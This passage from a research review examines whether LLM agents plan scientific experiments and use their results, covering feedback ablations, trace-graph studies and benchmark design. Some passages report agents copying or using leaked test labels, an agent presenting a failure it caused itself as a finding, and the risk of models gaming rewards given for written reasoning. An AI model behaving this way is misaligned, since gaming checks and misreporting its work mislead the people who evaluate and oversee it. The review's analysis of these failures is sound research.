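| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 |

Scrambling the results did not reduce the number of hits Claude found overall. IL2 has 654 hits, so 640 genes picked at random would include about 23, and Claude found well over twice as many even with false results. It was therefore picking genes from what it already knew about biology. Gupta and colleagues report the same insensitivity to feedback for smaller models and for searches among molecules, and conclude that these models don't design experiments from the results in their prompt.

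A test like this means little unless the true results contain useful information. On IL2 they clearly did, because a standard statistical method found 147.8 hits. On IFNG, another standard method found up to 74 hits, compared with about 33 expected by chance. On the other three datasets, the best standard method found only 38 to 42 hits, also compared with about 33 by chance. The finding that Claude ignored useful evidence therefore rests mainly on IL2 and IFNG.

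### Newer models that do use their results

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* They used data from Cell Painting, a technique in which biologists stain parts of thousands of cells and measure the cells' appearance under a microscope. In each of ten rounds, the agent chose 100 of about 8,000 genes, trying to find those whose loss changes one feature, such as the brightness of the nucleus. The researchers ran ten of these campaigns for each of ten features.

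With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent averaged 29.3 hits when it saw its true results, 20.4 when it saw no results and 18.4 when it saw scrambled ones. Random choice found 11.0. Scrambled results did the most harm on features where hits were rare, apparently because the agent used its budget following false leads.

True results raised the older Sonnet 4.5's average only from 20.1 hits to 21.8, but the model may still have used them. About 45% of the genes it proposed weren't in the library (9% for Sonnet 4.6), so the program replaced many of its choices with random ones. The missing genes were real and came from the right families, which suggests that the model was following up on its hits without checking whether the genes were in the library.

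*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, compared methods on 20 past gene screens, again with ten rounds of 100 genes. Its main score is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice. Hiding the results consistently lowered the language models' scores, but not by much. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 4.71 to 4.38, and GLM-5.1's fell from 4.00 to 3.65. Both models kept about nine tenths of their lead over random choice, while Sonnet 4.6 kept only about half in Wainrib and colleagues' test.

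The results contained more useful information than the language models extracted from them. Edwards and colleagues trained a much more specialised network on 1,349 older screens to use a new screen's results. In one example, after the network had tested 300 genes and found 24 hits, its next batch of 100 contained 11 hits when it was given the identities of those 24 genes, and 7 when it wasn't. On average, Gemini did well in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the network started slowly and kept improving. When Gemini chose the first three batches and the network chose the other seven, the combination scored 5.67, better than either alone.

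### Why the studies disagree

The newer studies differ from Gupta and colleagues' in several ways at once.

The difference between scrambling and hiding results probably isn't the reason. Hiding them tests whether the results help, while scrambling them also tests whether false results mislead the agent. But when Wainrib and colleagues tried both with Sonnet 4.6, the agent lost about 9 hits with one method and 11 with the other.

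The model's generation is a better explanation. Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 used the same scaffold and prompts, but only 4.6 clearly benefited from its results. Missing genes can't easily explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure, because Gupta and colleagues' datasets cover nearly all human protein-coding genes. If that model had named relatives of its hits, they would almost always have been available to test.

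The task and the prompt matter too. Genes that work together often affect the cell in similar ways, and in the Cell Painting data this pattern is strong enough to be very useful. Wainrib and colleagues also made this pattern easier to exploit. Their scaffold takes up to the first four letters of each hit's name and shows the model the five most common beginnings. They then prompt the model to test genes with similar names. So if CHD4 is a hit, the model gets a strong suggestion to try CHD1 and CHD2. A short script could follow the same suggestion, and without a comparison with such a script, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the model's own reasoning.

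The effect may also have been too small for the 2025 study to detect. In Edwards and colleagues' test, true results raised the two models' scores by 8% to 10%. On IL2, a gain of that size would be about five hits, which could easily go undetected in an average of five runs.

A more direct test is whether an agent's choices change, rather than its score. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a record of 24 past trials of four ways to collect data for a classifier, then asked which it would use next. If method A scored 0.9 in the record and method B scored 0.1, a sensible agent should prefer A, and it should switch to B if the two scores are swapped. Swapping scores in this way changed the model's choices, but moving whole entries to different places in the record, with each method keeping its own score, didn't. In a separate test of experiment planning over several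 rounds, false past scores changed what agents explored and worsened the final outcome, even though the agents also received new measurements.

Current models, then, do use information about which experiment produced which result. How much this helps them is less clear, and using it well would be harder in a real laboratory. Karim and Keon note that in Wainrib and colleagues' test, the results come from a completed screen and the agent can't measure a gene twice. The agent therefore never has to decide whether a surprising hit is just noise.

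### Advice that worked as well the first time

In both gene studies, removing the results left the agent with only prior knowledge. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) asked the narrower question of whether a language model's advice improves when the model can revise it after each round of results.

The study replayed 36 sets of measurements on protein variants. Each replay began with 96 measurements, about what fits on one laboratory plate, and added 96 more in each of six rounds. Claude Opus 5, a language model, adjusted the settings of a smaller statistical model that predicted which variants work best. It could also change the rule that the smaller model used to pick the next 96 variants, but it didn't pick variants itself.

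When the language model could revise its advice every round, the system scored 0.391 on a measure of how many of the best unseen variants it identified. It scored 0.390 when the model gave advice only in the first round. The uncertainty range for the difference is −0.012 to +0.013, so repeated revision may still help or hurt a little. When the model chose only the rule for picking plates, the system scored 0.377, no better than fixed rules, which scored 0.380 to 0.384. Picking variants at random scored 0.349.

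The results clearly mattered, since the fixed rules also used them and did better than random choice, but ordinary code was enough to apply those rules. The language model did help by improving the settings of the statistical model when the rule for choosing measurements was already fixed. Those comparisons were exploratory, and Zeng and Luo didn't test whether a single round of advice would have done as well there.

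### Using results without looking ahead

In Wainrib and colleagues' test, the agent gained much of its advantage by following up on hits within protein complexes (groups of proteins that work as a unit). When one member of a complex was a hit, the agent tested the other members in the next batch. This is a sensible response to the evidence, but it requires no planning beyond the next batch. The task rewards this tactic because the agent only has to collect hits, much as an MLE-bench agent only has to raise its score.

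Edwards and colleagues' network is another example. It uses results better than the language models do, yet it fills each batch with the 100 genes that currently score highest, without comparing different series of experiments. Its last stage of training rewarded whole ten-round campaigns, so the scores may partly reflect a gene's value for later rounds. Any such foresight would come from a good one-step estimate, not from searching ahead.

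The eight-mechanism example shows why a feedback ablation can't detect lookahead. Suppose an evaluator replaces every observation with one from another randomly chosen run, so that it reveals nothing about the mechanism at work. Any agent then has a 1/8 chance of naming the right mechanism, so success falls from 62.5% to 12.5% for the greedy agent and from 100% to 12.5% for the planner. Both fall to chance because they depend entirely on their observations, even though only the planner looks ahead.

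The ablation can also miss real planning. The planner in that example can decide to build the instrument and take one reading before it has observed anything, so false observations would spoil its answer but not its choice of experiments. In the gene screens, the score counts only hits and the agent never has to give an answer, so an agent that had carefully worked out a fixed list of 640 genes would lose nothing when Gupta and colleagues scrambled the results.

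An adaptive plan specifies what to do after each possible result, so an agent whose choices never change when its results do can't be following one. If its choices do change, it may be planning several experiments ahead or only choosing the best next one, and the ablation can't distinguish between the two.

### A solution left where the agent could see it

Scrambling tests whether an agent uses the results it expects. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent finds something valuable it wasn't expecting. They put complete solutions into the environments of three existing benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of faults to repair in real software, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, which consists of everyday jobs in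 simulated apps, such as managing emails, it was a command that was documented as returning the complete solution.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning. On AppWorld, the documentation appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, but the model used the command in only 0.5%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack curiosity about their environment and look things up without changing their approach based on what they find.

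An agent might also leave a file called "solution" alone because opening it looks like cheating. Some of the results count against this explanation. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench 46% of the time, up from 18%. Giving agents a dedicated tool for editing files made them less likely to use the solution, although the tool has no bearing on whether using it is honest. Habit explains both results better. On AppWorld, though, extra reasoning made almost no difference, so agents there may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating.

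A prompt that told agents to explore before acting also raised their scores by an average of 2.6 points on the original benchmarks, where there was no solution to find. This makes it more likely that the agents were missing useful information in ordinary tasks too.

An experimenter who doesn't react to surprises can still plan a good series of experiments in advance and carry it out. But in the antibiotic example, suppose the pump-blocker has no effect and the cells unexpectedly have thicker walls. An agent that records the thick walls but continues down its list of enzymes fails to use the evidence it needs for a better experiment. Models showed a similar weakness in data analysis on GeneBench-Pro.

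## What the records of agents' work show about their reasoning

An agent that sees thickened cell walls but keeps working down its list of enzymes may still name the right mechanism. Its score won't show that it ignored a clue, but its trace might. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times and studied their reasoning as well as their scores. They conclude that agents can carry out scientific workflows but don't treat evidence in the way that lets science correct itself. The experiments are extensive, but some of the best-known numbers are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear.

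### Eight domains and three models

In four of the eight domains, the agent has to carry out a well-defined procedure. These domains are simulating molecules, building models of catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict the properties of materials, and operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, the agent has to form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, work out a hidden network of resistors, or find out which metal ions are in a solution. The eighth, planning how to make a molecule from ingredients one can buy, falls between these two groups.

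The ion task comes closest to a test of planning. The agent adds reagents, watches for colour changes and solids, and can hold a sample in a flame. It has a limited volume of the solution, so every wasted test leaves less for later ones. The easiest version has three to five common ions to consider, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react similarly.

Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b, each in two simple scaffolds. One was ReAct, in which the model writes a thought before each action, and the other used the model's built-in format for calling tools. The best agents scored nearly full marks on guided versions of the molecular simulation and surface construction tasks, but no agent reached 60% on the hardest ion and spectra tasks.

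In a statistical model of these results, the AI models' reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for only 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues infer that better scaffolds alone can't fix agents' reasoning. But their two scaffolds differ mainly in how the AI model writes down its actions, so the comparison can't show what a more elaborate scaffold would do.

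### Turning a trace into a graph

To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers took a balanced sample of ReAct traces, apparently 626, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each one in two passes. In the first pass, it marked hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments (interpretations of a result) and commitments (sticking to an answer without enough support). In the second, it drew arrows between them to show, for example, that a piece of evidence informs a judgment, that a judgment contradicts a hypothesis, or that one hypothesis replaces another. A program then searched the resulting graphs for good and bad reasoning patterns.

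One of the published examples shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 trying to identify a molecule that it believed was an isopropyl ester. It simulated the spectrum of that ester and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had only three. It wrote that the molecule therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester. The central part of the graph looks like this:

test (simulate the spectrum) → **observes** → evidence (six hydrogens instead of three) → **informs** → judgment (not an isopropyl ester) → **contradicts** → hypothesis (isopropyl ester)

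The agent attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway. The graph therefore contains a contradiction but no arrow from the hypothesis to a better one, which a careful chemist would have added.

### What the main rates count

Agents left evidence unused in 68% of traces, and in 53% they stated a hypothesis that they never tested. In 71%, they never revised a belief. They revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of traces, and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%.

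The first figure doesn't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. It means that 68% of traces contained at least one result with no arrow leading onward. Suppose a trace has ten results, and each has an 11% chance of going unused, independently of the others. Then

1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 69%

of traces would contain an unused result, even though the agents used 89% of what they found. Some results also deserve no further thought. The labelling rules count every reply from a tool as evidence, which could include a message confirming that the agent has saved a file. That may be part of the reason why the rate was higher in the workflow domains (82%) than in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%).

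The differences between models also suggest that this rate is a poor measure of bad reasoning. The table shows the share of each model's traces that contained a pattern, averaged across domains.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result that the agent never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis that it never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No revised belief in the whole trace | 57% | 78% | 82% |
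| A revision prompted by contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction that it left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best of the three on the tasks but had the highest rate of unused evidence. It also tended to call more tools, which gave it more results to leave unused. GPT-OSS-120b's rates are also hard to interpret, because 41% of its traces contained malformed responses, such as tool calls that the scaffold couldn't read.

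The rate of revision should be measured only among agents that meet contrary evidence, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right, or that is following a standard procedure, has nothing to revise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a belief in 41% of traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, while GPT-4o did the two about equally often. One trace can contain both, so these figures don't give an exact rate of revision, but they suggest that agents respond to contradictions much more often than the 26% figure implies. Leaving a contradiction unresolved in 23% of traces, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, is still a serious fault in a scientist.

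### How far to trust the labels

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled its own traces as well as those of the other two models. A bigger worry is that several of the bad patterns consist of a missing arrow, and the labelling instructions made missing arrows likely. They told the model to leave out any arrow it was unsure about and not to infer thoughts the agent hadn't written down. The model was also given only 20 messages at a time, so it could miss when the agent used a result much later.

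Ríos-García and colleagues checked the labels by having three experts review 25 traces. The experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels and arrows, but they appear to have judged only the arrows that the model had drawn. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that those arrows are right, but it gives little indication of how many are missing. This problem affects the rate of unresolved contradictions less, because the labeller first has to find a contradiction in the text.

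The appendix also gives conflicting rates of belief revision. Its table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 revising beliefs after contrary evidence in 41% of traces and GPT-4o in 21%, but an introductory paragraph gives 4% and 1%. The table is probably right, since its three rates average 25%, close to the 26% in the main text.

### Starting an agent partway through a run

Labels play no part in another of the paper's experiments, which tested whether agents do better when they start from somebody else's good work. Ríos-García and colleagues first ran each task 15 times and kept the traces of successful and failed attempts. They chose tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%, so that both kinds were available. They then did the following:

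1. Pick an earlier trace at random from the successes or the failures.
2. Copy either its first one or two steps, or everything except its last one or two.
3. Run the copied tool calls again, so that the simulated laboratory is in the right state.
4. Let the agent continue as if it had taken those steps itself.

When the task was to train a predictor of material properties, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate. In the ion and spectra tasks, early steps gave little or no benefit, and the success rate jumped only when the agent received nearly the whole run.

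Ríos-García and colleagues take this as evidence that context can't repair poor reasoning in hypothesis-driven work. A simpler explanation for the early steps is that copying them adds nothing. The first two actions in identifying a molecule may well be to request two standard spectra, which the agent would probably have done anyway. A partial trace, unlike an expert's plan, also leaves out what to do next. The playbooks in the drug-discovery benchmark covered the whole task and helped a great deal. The experiment measured success rates, not graph patterns, so it can't show that the bad patterns persisted in the runs that received help.

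When agents in the ion and spectra tasks took over a failed run near its end, they succeeded at most 12% of the time, compared with 20% to 80% when the same kind of agent started fresh. In the ion task, part of the drop may come from the limited sample, since rerunning failed steps uses up solution needed for new tests. The spectra task has no such limit, and agents could in principle have distrusted the inherited work and gone back to the original spectra. The most likely explanation is that they treat earlier conclusions in their own history as settled, though they may also have had few steps left.

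In these two domains, the chance that every attempt in a series succeeds falls below 5% within four to six attempts. This result adds less than it seems to, because ordinary success rates are enough to produce it. An agent that succeeds half the time would succeed five times in a row only 3% of the time.

### Whether stronger models reason differently

All three models have since been surpassed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better models know more and make fewer mistakes but reason with the same structure. If so, the models' age matters little. But in November 2026, Kuroki and colleagues reported that stronger and weaker models reason differently, mainly in how well they turn hypotheses into tests.

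The two studies overlap less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-4o is the only model that appears in both. Ríos-García and colleagues searched whole runs for patterns, while Kuroki and colleagues graded the text before a single choice of experiment. The tasks also required different kinds of updating. Kuroki and colleagues told their agents how well each mechanism fitted, so the agents could update their beliefs by picking the best fits. An agent in the spectra task has to notice for itself that a signal is wrong and then think of another molecule. A model could do well at the first task and badly at the second.

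Even so, the older study gives some support to the newer one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its beliefs after contrary evidence about twice as often as GPT-4o and three times as often as GPT-OSS-120b, which is evidence against the claim that all models share one pattern. Kuroki and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and one other model were noticeably worse at explaining how the remaining hypotheses differ. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but both studies suggest that stronger models handle hypotheses better. Neither study tested today's best models, so neither shows whether those models still leave contradictions unresolved.

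### Going back to an earlier decision

The more recent *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 98 realistic tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The agents got often messy data from real experiments and had to decide how to process it and what conclusions the data supported. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored highest, with 57.4 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code with 57.3.

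Changing the scaffold from Codex to Claude Code made a large difference here, raising GLM-5.3-Flash's score by 14 points and lowering Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 15. So the 1.5% that Ríos-García and colleagues attribute to scaffolds doesn't apply to the more elaborate ones that people use in practice.

Zhang and colleagues read traces of failed attempts and describe limited self-correction as one of three recurring weaknesses. Agents checked whether their code ran and whether the right files existed, but often not whether the results made scientific sense. For example, to work out a crystal structure from X-ray data, agents first had to identify the crystal's symmetry. When the resulting structure was chemically implausible, they often kept refining it instead of reconsidering the symmetry, which may have been wrong. In a physics task, an agent varied the settings of a simulation to check that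 its answer was stable. Several settings gave almost identical values, and the agent took this as a successful check, although the settings may have had no effect on the calculation.

In one case, the agent had to propose a small set of DNA constructs for a laboratory to build next. Measurements of the constructs were meant to separate the effects of several factors, such as which genetic part was used and where it was placed. The agent wrote valid DNA sequences and checked them carefully, but it paid too little attention to whether the set as a whole would separate those effects. An agent with this weakness would run valid experiments and still be unable to interpret the results.

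Zhang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each failure is. Agents also sometimes corrected themselves. One agent measuring particles in a microscope image noticed that its program was cutting long particles into pieces, so it changed the method.

Research staff have seen similar problems when they give agents their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran at the research organisation Epoch AI. The agent was testing other language models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Either weak models or the low limit could have explained the failures, and the agent could have found out which by repeating a few failed runs with a higher limit, a quick experiment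 at level 4 of the laboratory example.

The follow-up by Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, which fits the failure to backtrack in SciWorkBench. But they may have stopped at their first attempts because they misjudged the quality of their work, a problem that more planning wouldn't fix. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

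### What a trace adds to a score

A final score often doesn't show why an agent failed. In a test that Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as a recent one by human researchers. They achieved at most 15% of its improvement, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Poor ideas, uninformative experiments or misread results could each explain this, and each calls for a different remedy. A trace of the agents' work can show which of them occurred. It can also show that an agent reached a correct answer by luck, or kept it despite evidence against it.

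Traces record what an agent wrote, which may differ from what determined its choices. Ríos-García and colleagues give an example, though they use it to illustrate agents not using evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules, all with 18 carbon atoms, including the right answer. It wrote that it would look back at the list and focus on the candidates with a certain chemical group, which suggests that it was using its evidence. But it then tested methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which has 16 carbon atoms and so can't have been on the list.

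The opposite error is also possible. If an agent sees a white solid form and chooses the right next reagent without writing why, the labelling rules would record the white solid as unused.

Training could make agents' written reasoning even less reliable. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest using their framework to reward good reasoning during training. If the reward depends on what the graph looks like, a model could earn it by mentioning every result and announcing more revisions, without choosing better experiments. Kuroki and colleagues saw a mild version of this when a more explicit prompt improved their models' written predictions but didn't clearly improve accuracy. One SciWorkBench task requires the agent to submit its own graph of evidence, with at least 12 steps for full marks. The graph may be a sound argument for the conclusion, but the agent can write it after reaching that conclusion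 in another way.

An agent's actions are better evidence of its reasoning than its own description of them. Kuroki and colleagues checked how often agents chose extreme concentrations of both substrate and catalyst. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 26% of its experiments and the simulation-based method in 25%. Gemini therefore didn't choose extremes every time, but the similar rates don't show that it chose them on the same basis as the simulation-based method. Feedback ablations provide stronger evidence because they show whether an agent's choices change when its results do.

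None of these graphs has a category for preparing a later experiment, so they are misleading about planning. In the eight-mechanism problem, the greedy agent's probes would produce a graph full of tested hypotheses and beliefs revised after contrary evidence, which Ríos-García and colleagues count as good scientific practice. When the planner builds its instrument, the message that the instrument is ready contains no evidence about the mechanism, so it could count as unused evidence. The planner also never revises a belief, because it never needs to guess. The greedy agent would therefore look like the better scientist in these graphs, although it names the right mechanism less often.

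## What a benchmark would need to detect planning over experiments

A greedy agent can leave a more scientific-looking trace than a planner, so a benchmark for planning should judge agents by the experiments they choose, in tasks where they can't choose well without planning. An agent can score well without planning if it remembers the answer, tries everything, follows a fixed recipe, greedily picks the best next experiment each time or exploits a flaw in the grading. A good planner can also score badly because it can't operate the controls. The benchmark needs to rule out each of these explanations. It should also test planning directly, by changing the consequences of the agent's choices and checking whether the choices change too.

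### New laws and simple controls

An agent that already knows the law it is supposed to discover doesn't need experiments, so the benchmark's laws must be new and hidden. The names of the variables must not reveal them either. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) gives five leading models the same optimisation problems in three forms: with full biochemical names, with generic labels but the same chemical descriptors, and as an abstract search with no hint of the subject. The underlying function stays the same, so the difference in scores between forms shows how much a model relies on prior knowledge. A benchmark can also create new laws by combining known ones in unfamiliar ways. Of the 57 enzyme worlds in *Model Discovery Agent*, nine follow a standard mechanism and 48 combine several.

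An agent can also remember a plan without knowing the law, for example by building the only available instrument out of habit. Hassoon and Dredze therefore add useless tools at every stage of their chain, each priced the same as the tool the agent needs. An agent that builds at random, or builds whatever is new, then wastes most of its budget. Their planner still built only the tools it needed.

The controls should be simple, ideally a short menu of experiments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used mazes that the agent could see in full. In partly hidden mazes, even leading models kept retracing their steps, which made it hard to tell poor navigation from a lack of goal-directedness. A benchmark can also test each skill separately. If an agent can build the instrument when told to and read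 it correctly, its failure to build the instrument in the full task has some other cause.

### Scarce experiments and fixed recipes

An agent that can run enough experiments can succeed by brute force, so a benchmark must make each experiment use up something the agent can't get back. In the eight-mechanism example, a greedy agent with B units names the right mechanism with probability (B + 1)/8, for B up to 7. The planner always succeeds with at least 3 units.

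| Budget | Greedy agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 75% | 100% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

A tight budget makes planning much easier to detect. With 3 units, a greedy agent has only a 3% chance of getting five runs in a row right, so five perfect runs are good evidence that an agent isn't choosing greedily. With 6 units, it takes 23 perfect runs to bring that chance below 5%. The budget must also cover restarts, because an agent that can reset the world after a bad experiment without spending units has an unlimited budget.

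A two-line script could match the planner in this example, because building the instrument and then taking a reading is a fixed sequence that doesn't use any result until the end. The benchmark needs tasks where the right preparation depends on an earlier result.

Suppose there are 16 equally likely mechanisms, eight involving pumps and eight involving enzymes. A sorting test takes 1 unit and shows which family the mechanism belongs to. Each family has its own instrument, which takes 2 units to build and 1 unit to use. The instrument identifies any mechanism in its own family but gives a blank reading for the other. Probes still take 1 unit each, and the agent has 4 units.

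| Strategy | Success |
|---|---|
| Greedy: sort, then probe up to three times | 50% |
| Best fixed list: build the pump instrument, take a reading, probe one enzyme mechanism | 62.5% |
| Adaptive plan: sort, build the matching instrument, take a reading | 100% |

The greedy agent starts well by running the sorting test, which gives a full bit of information, but then it chooses weak probes over building an instrument. The fixed list includes building an instrument, but half the time that instrument is useless. Only an agent that uses the sorting result to choose which instrument to build always succeeds. A benchmark should therefore report the score of the best fixed list as well as that of the greedy agent.

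### Tasks where one-step choice fails

A test of planning can easily fail to reward planning, as psychologists learned from the two-step task. In this standard test, a person picks one of two options. Each option leads to its own second-stage choice 70% of the time and to the other option's second-stage choice the rest of the time. The second choice may win money. Planners and people who repeat whatever won last time should show different patterns of choices. But *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* simulated both strategies and found that planning earned no more, so total winnings don't show whether a person planned.

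The pattern of choices can also mislead. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that strategies without planning can look like planning in some versions of the task. For example, a person can learn to choose a certain option after a win in one place, without thinking about where that option leads. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a remedy, which is to occasionally reverse the links between options and places. The learned association then stops working, while a planner only has to update its knowledge of the links.

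For experiments, the remedy is to use worlds in which greedy choice provably fails and the best possible plan is known. A useful score is

planning margin = (agent's success − greedy success) / (best possible success − greedy success).

In the eight-mechanism example with 4 units, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a margin of (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47, and one that succeeds 62.5% of the time has a margin of zero, even if its reasoning looks thoughtful. The greedy baseline must be strong, because Sengupta's results show that a better description of the unknown can sometimes replace lookahead.

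The one-step reference method of Kuroki and colleagues can't supply the best possible score, and wouldn't even if it were improved as they suggest, by averaging over uncertainty in the reaction constants.

### Sealed grading

Agents have already copied test labels in early trials of ScienceAgentBench and used leaked ones in MLE-bench. In a sealed design, the hidden laws, the budget counter and the grader run on a separate machine. The agent can only request an experiment and receive its result. Each evaluation uses new worlds, so answers from earlier evaluations don't help. The agent also has to state its conclusion, so it can't pass by copying something that works, as agents could with the soil in DiscoveryWorld.

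Knowing the best plan also helps catch cheating. In the eight-mechanism example, no strategy can succeed more than 25% of the time after using 1 unit without cheating. An agent that does much better over many runs has another source of information.

### What mice do when the reward loses its value

All these requirements concern the task. Animal researchers can test directly whether an expected consequence drives an action. Their test, outcome devaluation, separates goal-directed actions from habits. The experimenter trains an animal to do something for a reward, makes the reward worthless, and then watches whether the animal still does it. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), an animal that acts for the outcome should stop, while an animal acting from habit should continue, because nothing has happened to the action itself.

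Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, taught mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group spent two days on the final stage of training and the other spent seven. Each mouse was then tested on two days. Before one test it had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had earned in training, and before the other it had the same access to the other flavour. In each test it could press the lever for ten minutes but got no drink. The two-day group pressed less after free access to the flavour they had earned, while the seven-day group pressed about equally in both tests.

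In another test, the drink arrived automatically every 20 seconds, and pressing the lever restarted the 20-second wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others, so they got fewer drinks. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, overtrained mice adjusted to both changes.

The ten minutes without rewards matter because, if pressing had still produced the drink, the mouse could have learned by tasting it that it no longer wanted any. Without that feedback, a change in behaviour has to come from what the mouse already knows about the lever and the drink. A benchmark should likewise judge an agent on what it does immediately after a change, before it can learn from any new result.

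### Changing the question in the eight-mechanism example

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define an agent more narrowly, as a system that would change how it acts if it learned that its actions affect the world differently.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is ice, so it goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

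(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70,

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two numbers swap. A mouse that knows this and counts as an agent will go left. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe achieves something too, but it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

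A benchmark should state the new goal or rule plainly, because an agent, like the mouse, can't respond to a change it doesn't know about, such as a smaller budget.

We can change the eight-mechanism example in two simple ways. In the first, the agent needs to know only whether mechanism 1 is the right one. It can find that out with a single probe, which takes 1 unit, while building and reading the instrument would take 3. In the second, the budget falls to 2 units, which is enough to build the instrument but not to read it. The table shows whether each type of agent builds the instrument.

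| | Original, 4 units | Only mechanism 1 matters | 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent | No | No | No |
| Agent with a habit of building | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planner | Yes | No | No |

The greedy agent acts correctly in both changed versions, so success there is evidence of planning only if the same agent also builds in the original. The benchmark must also record more than the final answer, because when only mechanism 1 matters, the habitual builder still gets the right answer and just wastes 2 units. With a budget of 2, its habit does lower its score, because it has to guess blindly and succeeds 12.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for an agent that probes.

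An agent could pass these versions with a crude rule, such as "build when there are many possibilities and enough units". A graded change is harder to pass that way. Suppose building succeeds with probability w, and the agent sees at once whether it has. After a failure, the agent has 2 units left for probes. Building first therefore succeeds with probability

w + (1 − w) × 0.375,

while using all 4 units on probes succeeds with probability 0.625. The two are equal when w is 0.4. A planner should build if the agent's instructions put the chance of success at 60%, and shouldn't if they put it at 20%. An agent that switches close to 40%, and moves its switching point correctly when the prices change, is behaving as if it compares the results of both plans.

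*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses switching points in a similar way. Its algorithm mixes two situations in different proportions and finds the mixture at which the best decision changes. It then uses that mixture to recover the causal relationships that a successful agent must respond to.

### Ability, effort and distraction

An agent may fail to build the instrument because it doesn't see the point or because it doesn't make the effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure effort separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities and resources towards a given goal, and compute

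goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

One of their tasks is to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The agent can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues first ask the agent only for the height of one block, to find out how well it can measure. They then simulate how good its towers would be if it measured that carefully in the full task.

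Most models did worse than their abilities allowed, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, but continued without doing so. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. The models date from early 2025 and earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but failing to gather enough evidence before acting would be a serious fault in an experimenter.

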